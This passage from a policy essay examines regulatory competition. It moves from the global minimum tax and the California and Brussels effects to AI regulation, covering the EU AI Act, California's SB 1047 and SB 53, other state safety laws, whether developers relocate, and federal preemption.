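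Headline tax rates also understate the change. The EU Tax Observatory's *The New Face of Corporate Tax Competition* (2025) reports that over about a decade the average headline rate fell from 23 to 21 per cent, while the tax that multinationals actually paid fell from 20.8 to 18.1 per cent of their profits. As with labour standards, some of the loosening was harder to see, since part of the difference came from governments narrowing the range of profits they tax.

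### The global minimum tax

In 2021 most of the world's governments agreed to limit tax competition by setting a minimum rate. Multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. Countries began applying the rules in 2024.

Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. It pays €5 million, which is €10 million short of the 15 per cent minimum (ignoring an allowance for payroll and equipment). The host country can collect the difference itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule", and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". A low-tax country that refuses to join therefore gives up the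 money to other governments and saves the company little. In the two-jurisdiction example, this reduces *g*, the revenue a government gains by loosening alone.

The early results are encouraging. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that brokered the agreement, estimated that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's corporate tax revenue, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ (2026). *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* (2026), by OECD researchers, compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. Effective tax rates rose for the companies above the threshold, and there was little sign that they invested less or cut jobs. But the comparison covers only one year, and companies near the threshold are much smaller than Apple or Microsoft, which have far more to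 gain from reorganising to reduce their tax.

Low-tax countries are collecting much of the money. Ireland expects €5 billion from the 15 per cent rate in 2027, according to the Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Speck reports in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026) that Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the increase. Speck asks whether countries will now compete through tax incentives instead, as Revesz would have predicted.

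The floor also has a large gap. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement with the United States. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains that groups with an American parent are exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for financial years starting in 2026 or later. They still owe any top-up tax that a host country itself charges, so Ireland keeps its revenue. But if a tax haven abolished its own top-up tax, other countries could no longer use those two rules to collect the difference from an American group, and only the United States' own taxes on foreign profits would limit the group's tax saving.

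The exemption assumes there is no material risk that companies will pay less than 15 per cent. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, doubts that American law is strict enough to justify the exemption. Countries also have to write the arrangement into their own laws, and Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* reports that officials expect this to take time.

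### The California effect

Moving production does not exempt a firm from a rule that applies where the product is sold. A carmaker has to meet California's emission limits on every new car it sells there, whether it builds the car in Michigan, Germany or Japan. It can avoid the rule only by giving up the state's customers, who buy more than a tenth of the new cars sold in the United States.

In *Trading Up*, David Vogel argued that strict rules in a market like this can spread. The simplest reason is the cost of making two versions of a product. Suppose cleaner engines add $200 to the cost of a car, while designing, testing and stocking a separate version for laxer states costs $300 million. A company that sells a million cars in those states would spend $200 million to give them all cleaner engines, so it builds every car to California's standard. If it sells three million, the cleaner engines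 cost $600 million and the separate version is cheaper. Carmakers sold "49-state" cars for years, with different equipment from those they sold in California.

Companies that have already paid to meet a strict standard may also want it to apply to their competitors. That gives them a reason to ask for stricter rules, the opposite of what firms want in the Delaware effect. Vogel's example is the German car industry of the 1980s, which was already fitting catalytic converters to cars for the American market. German companies were more willing to accept similar limits in Europe than French and Italian makers of small cars were. In 1989 the European Community adopted limits for small cars comparable to the American ones.

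California can set its own emission standards for new vehicles only because Congress lets it. The Clean Air Act bars states from doing so, but California, which regulated these emissions before the federal government did, can ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, and each state that joins California adds to the market for cars that meet the stricter set.

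In December 2024 the agency granted a waiver for California's most ambitious rule yet, which required 35 per cent of new cars in the 2026 model year to be zero-emission vehicles or qualifying plug-in hybrids, rising to 100 per cent by 2035. Eleven other states had adopted the rule. In May 2025 Congress voted to cancel this waiver and two others for trucks, using the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn recent federal rules by simple majority. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had concluded that the act did not cover waivers. President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

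Unless a court sets the resolutions aside, California cannot enforce the cancelled standards, and the agency cannot approve substantially similar ones without a new law from Congress. The vote did not cover older waivers. California's market is as large as before, so the episode shows that market size is not enough if a higher level of government can take away the power to regulate sales.

### The Brussels effect

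The law professor Anu Bradford extended Vogel's argument to the European Union in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. She argued that the EU can set rules for much of the world without asking other governments to agree, if five conditions hold:

- **Market size.** Companies must want to keep selling there. Few global manufacturers would give up the EU's roughly 450 million consumers.
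- **Regulatory capacity.** Officials need the skill and powers to enforce the rules. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.
- **Strict standards.** The rules must be tougher than those elsewhere, or companies would already comply. The EU bans the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, which many countries still allow.
- **Inelastic targets.** Whatever the rule applies to must be unable to leave easily. Shoppers rarely emigrate to buy a different shampoo, but when Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, much of the trading moved to London.
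- **Non-divisibility.** It must be cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere. After the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple put it in new iPhones worldwide.

Apple's decision is an example of the de facto Brussels effect, in which a company applies EU rules outside Europe although no law there requires it. In the de jure form, another government writes similar rules into its own law, as Brazil did in 2018 with a data protection law modelled partly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies that already follow the EU's rules everywhere may support such laws because the laws add little to their costs and also bind their local competitors. Governments can also copy the EU for other reasons, such as saving the work of drafting a law, so a similar law is weak evidence of market pressure.

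### How often strict rules spread

Bradford's evidence is mostly case studies, which can show how EU rules spread but not what share of them do. Some broader studies find an effect. Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites around the time the GDPR took effect and found that they cut back their connections to outside technology companies, including those that collect personal data. Even websites not bound by the law did this.

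Trade can spread standards in a similar way. Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash (2009) found that developing countries had stronger labour laws when they exported to countries with strong labour laws, though the link with labour practices was weaker. Davies and Vadlamannati, by contrast, found that downward competition affected enforcement more than law. If both findings are right, a country could adopt stronger labour laws to match those of its customers while enforcing them less to attract investors.

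Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that when governments' rules converge, it is more often because governments agreed on a common standard or imitated one another than because they competed to loosen or tighten them. Magnuson (2015), in *The Race to the Middle*, argues that American states drift towards mainstream rules, partly because companies ask for familiar rules and partly because mainstream rules are less likely to provoke federal intervention.

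Strict rules often fail to spread when a company can treat markets separately. The EU has tightly restricted genetically modified crops since the late 1990s, yet more than 90 per cent of American maize and soybeans are genetically modified. Apple began to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU in 2024 because a European law required it, but did not extend the change elsewhere. Software companies can separate markets easily by switching features on or off according to where the user is.

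Facebook went further and changed which law applied to most of its users. Until 2018 its users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish company, so the GDPR would have covered them all. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook said it would move about 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to contracts with its American company. Their coverage depended on where Facebook had registered part of its business, so changing the contracts was enough to remove it. Its users in Europe stayed under the GDPR because the law also protects people in the EU when a foreign company offers them a service.

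## AI regulation: relocation, the Brussels effect and common rules

AI developers also deliver their products over the internet, so they can escape some strict rules as easily as Facebook did, but not others. People arguing about AI regulation often treat all rules alike in this respect, and they often fail to distinguish between two kinds of race.

### Races between governments and races between developers

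People who warn of a "race to the bottom" in AI may mean that governments will loosen rules to attract or keep AI companies, which is the Delaware effect, or that developers will cut safety work to release a model before a competitor does. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revised its safety policy to allow itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Developers would face this competitive pressure even if they were all in one country and couldn't leave.

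Evidence that AI companies don't move to avoid regulation weakens the argument that common rules are needed to prevent relocation, but not the argument that they are needed because developers compete with each other. Suppose two developers would each like to test for three months before a release, but each would lose customers by waiting alone. A law that makes both wait solves their problem, even if neither would move to avoid it.

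### Three arguments about relocation

Some opponents of strict local AI rules argue that a state or country should not adopt them because they drive companies away. OpenAI made this argument in August 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The argument holds only if moving frees a company from the rule, escaping the rule saves the company more than the move costs, and the state loses more from the departure than it gains from the rule.

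Others who fear that companies will leave conclude instead that governments should agree on minimum rules, as Cary proposed for company law. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international version in 2023. A new body would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard, and members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries. The proposal also assumes that enough large markets would join to make staying outside expensive.

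A third group thinks that a large market can regulate alone because companies will not give it up. Bradford argues this about the EU. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, made a similar argument in answer to OpenAI, saying that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so moving out of the state would not help.

Whether a company can escape a rule by moving depends on which models the rule covers. Opponents of local rules and supporters of a common minimum both assume that it can, while Wiener and Bradford deny it. Suppose a rule costs a developer $50 million a year. If it covers only models trained in the state, the developer can rent computers in a neighboring state for perhaps $5 million more. If it covers every model offered to the state's residents, the developer can escape it only by giving up those residents' subscriptions, which might be worth $2 billion.

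### A model of regulation and evasion

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes how governments and companies respond to each other as a game in three steps. A government first regulates what companies do on its own territory, since local rules are cheaper to enforce. Each company then complies, withdraws from the market, or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. For example, after a US appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which made the server's location irrelevant. Companies that expect a government to extend its law may not bother to move, which partly explains why evasion is fairly rare even for digital goods.

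When several governments set rules, companies can share what they gain from evasion with a lenient government. Ireland courted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. Four outcomes are possible, depending on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling the same product everywhere.

| Outcome | Conditions | Example |
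|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments tolerate some evasion, and adapting the product is cheap | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Separate rules are costly, and governments are close enough to agree | Merger control |
| Brussels effect | Governments do not agree, but companies follow the strictest rule everywhere | Apple's charging port |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Online content |

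Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with occasional cooperation. They doubt that the EU's rules will spread, because governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of security and sovereignty and will insist on their own rules even if that makes models worse or more expensive. Governments can also use their control over chips and data to impose their preferences. Splitting AI by country harms users less than splitting a social network, since they don't need to use the same AI system as their friends.

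This reasoning is convincing where rules conflict, as when one government wants a chatbot to suppress content that another protects. It is weaker for safety rules, because a developer can usually obey several governments' rules at once, as when it tests a model for the EU without breaking any law in Texas.

### Has the EU's AI Act spread?

Two years before the EU adopted its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively forecast that parts of it would spread through companies' products and other governments' laws. They thought this was most likely for large American companies' "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. A company that sold a separate version in the EU would often have to split the two early in development and then maintain both, so selling the compliant version everywhere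 could be cheaper.

Nobody can test that part of the forecast yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the act in June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the member states' final approval. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that companies need technical standards to show that they comply, and most of these are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), updated this October, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

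The amendment also added prohibitions, including one on apps that make fake nude images of real people. Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). A bigger retreat may follow on data. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that member states agreed in October on a negotiating position that would free up personal data for AI training.

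The act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice detailing these rules, but Meta refused. Most leading developers use a single safety framework in all their markets. This resembles a de facto Brussels effect, though Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, before the act existed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine American, European and voluntary frameworks, concludes that the EU probably did not export its model. Largely the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on all nine. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code.

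Some companies held products back instead. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta both kept new AI models out of Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. Apple's delay ended in 2025, when it brought its features to European iPhones.

Other governments have copied the EU selectively. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" systems, a category similar to the EU's "high-risk" systems, but its fines are far smaller. Japan passed a law without penalties in 2025, and Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Siegmann and Anderljung's cautious forecast about foreign laws has proved partly correct. They also mentioned briefly that Californian rules might shape American federal law, and CSIS finds that the main bipartisan draft in Congress follows the structure of the state laws.

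### Training, sale and siting

*Getty Images v. Stability AI* shows that copyright liability can depend on where a developer trains its model. Stability, a London company, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on rented computers in the United States. Getty sued in London, alleging that Stability had copied millions of its photographs, but dropped the claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that any of it took place in Britain. Getty argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy, which Stability had imported. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, reasoning that the model does not store the photographs. It did find limited trademark infringement, and it later let Getty appeal on the copyright point. Neither Stability's registration in London nor its British customers brought the training under British copyright law.

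The Stability case shows that a developer can avoid a rule by training abroad, but Stability may have used American computers simply because they were available. Google's motive was clearer when it scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" defence. The EU has tried to stop developers from avoiding its rules this way by requiring those who sell there to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Lancieri and colleagues think it is unclear whether that law applies to training in other countries.

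Most of the AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A company that moves from Paris to Texas but still offers its models in the EU has the same duties as before. The Act is harder to enforce against a developer with no staff or revenue in Europe, such as one that posts a model online for anyone to download, but the largest companies have both.

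American states compete hardest for data centres. More than 30 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Auditors for Virginia's legislature estimated in 2019 that about 90 per cent of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Texas raised its estimate of the 2025 cost of its own tax break from $130 million to $1 billion. In terms of the two-jurisdiction example, *g* is large for data centres.

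Residents increasingly think that data centres do more harm at home (a larger *h*). On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These harms fall mostly on the people voting, which makes a race to loosen rules less likely. The votes have little bearing on AI safety law, because a developer that builds in a friendlier county still has to follow the rules of every state where it offers its models.

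### State laws on AI safety

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely, and would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill focused only on the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security".

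A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill.

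New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey finds that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which he considers the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. Their definitions are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but Illinois will also require independent audits of large developers from 2028. OpenAI supports building a national standard from matching state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism".

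Illinois asked for more than California did, whereas in a race to the bottom it should have asked for less. But the shared template is weaker than what legislators first proposed. CSIS records that New York dropped mandatory audits and a ban on releasing models that pose too great a risk, and that California added an audit requirement to SB 53 and then removed it. The result looks more like the drift towards mainstream rules that Magnuson described than a race in either direction.

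Colorado retreated from its 2024 act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators first postponed the act from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court then blocked enforcement. By June legislators had advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected the governor to sign.

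### Did any developer move?

There does not seem to be a documented case of a leading developer moving its headquarters or researchers because of an AI safety law. OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX and X would leave California for Texas, but he blamed a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. xAI challenged Colorado's AI act in court. The lack of documented moves is only limited evidence that such laws don't drive developers away, because California dropped its strictest bill before anyone had to decide whether to leave, and a count of departures misses founders who start elsewhere.

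Fear that companies would leave probably played some part in Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. But California had only heard warnings, whereas companies had already left Delaware when it passed SB 21. Newsom also signed SB 53 when the same companies could have left just as easily, which suggests that the bills' requirements mattered more than the risk of companies leaving.

Lobbying explains more of the record than relocation does. The industry opposed most of the provisions that disappeared, such as shutdown powers and mandatory audits, and companies can lobby effectively without threatening to leave. Complaints about compliance costs are a separate matter, and they are often about rules differing rather than being strict. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".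 New York partly met this objection by matching California.

Critics of state regulation also complain that it spreads. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes how California's plan for labelling AI-generated content spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. If so, states are copying strict rules faster than developers are moving to places with lax ones.

Rivalry with China matters most in Washington. CSIS says the Trump administration aims to ensure that the United States wins the AI race, above all against China. A government with that aim may loosen rules even if no company can leave, because it fears that its own developers will fall behind. The EU's amendments were a response to missing standards, but they also had a similar motive, since their supporters spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness.

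### What federal preemption would do

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, can raise standards or remove them. Suppose one state requires developers to publish a safety plan and pass an audit, another requires only the plan, and a third requires nothing.

| | Strict state | Moderate state | Lax state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Plan and audit | Plan | Nothing |
| Federal minimum | Plan and audit | Plan | Plan |
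| Federal rule replacing state rules | Plan | Plan | Plan |
| Ban on state rules, no federal rule | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A federal minimum stops states from undercutting one another and lets a strict state keep its audit requirement. Replacing state rules with a single federal rule also ends any race to the bottom, but the strict state loses its audit requirement. A federal ban on state rules with nothing in their place leaves every state where a race to the bottom would have left it. Someone worried about compliance costs can consistently support such a ban, because it removes the differences between state rules, but someone who fears that states will undercut one another cannot.

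In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and a later attempt to add a ban to the annual defence bill also failed, as DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* recounts. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funds. The order alone could not repeal a state law, so the administration needed the courts in Colorado. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

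The Great American AI Act, a draft published in June 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would replace state rules with federal ones. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework proposed so far for the most advanced models, but thinks it preempts so much state law that it would do more harm than good as written.

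By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. Members of the Congress elected in November want stronger regulation, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. California, New York and Illinois have left room for a federal minimum, since all three let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).
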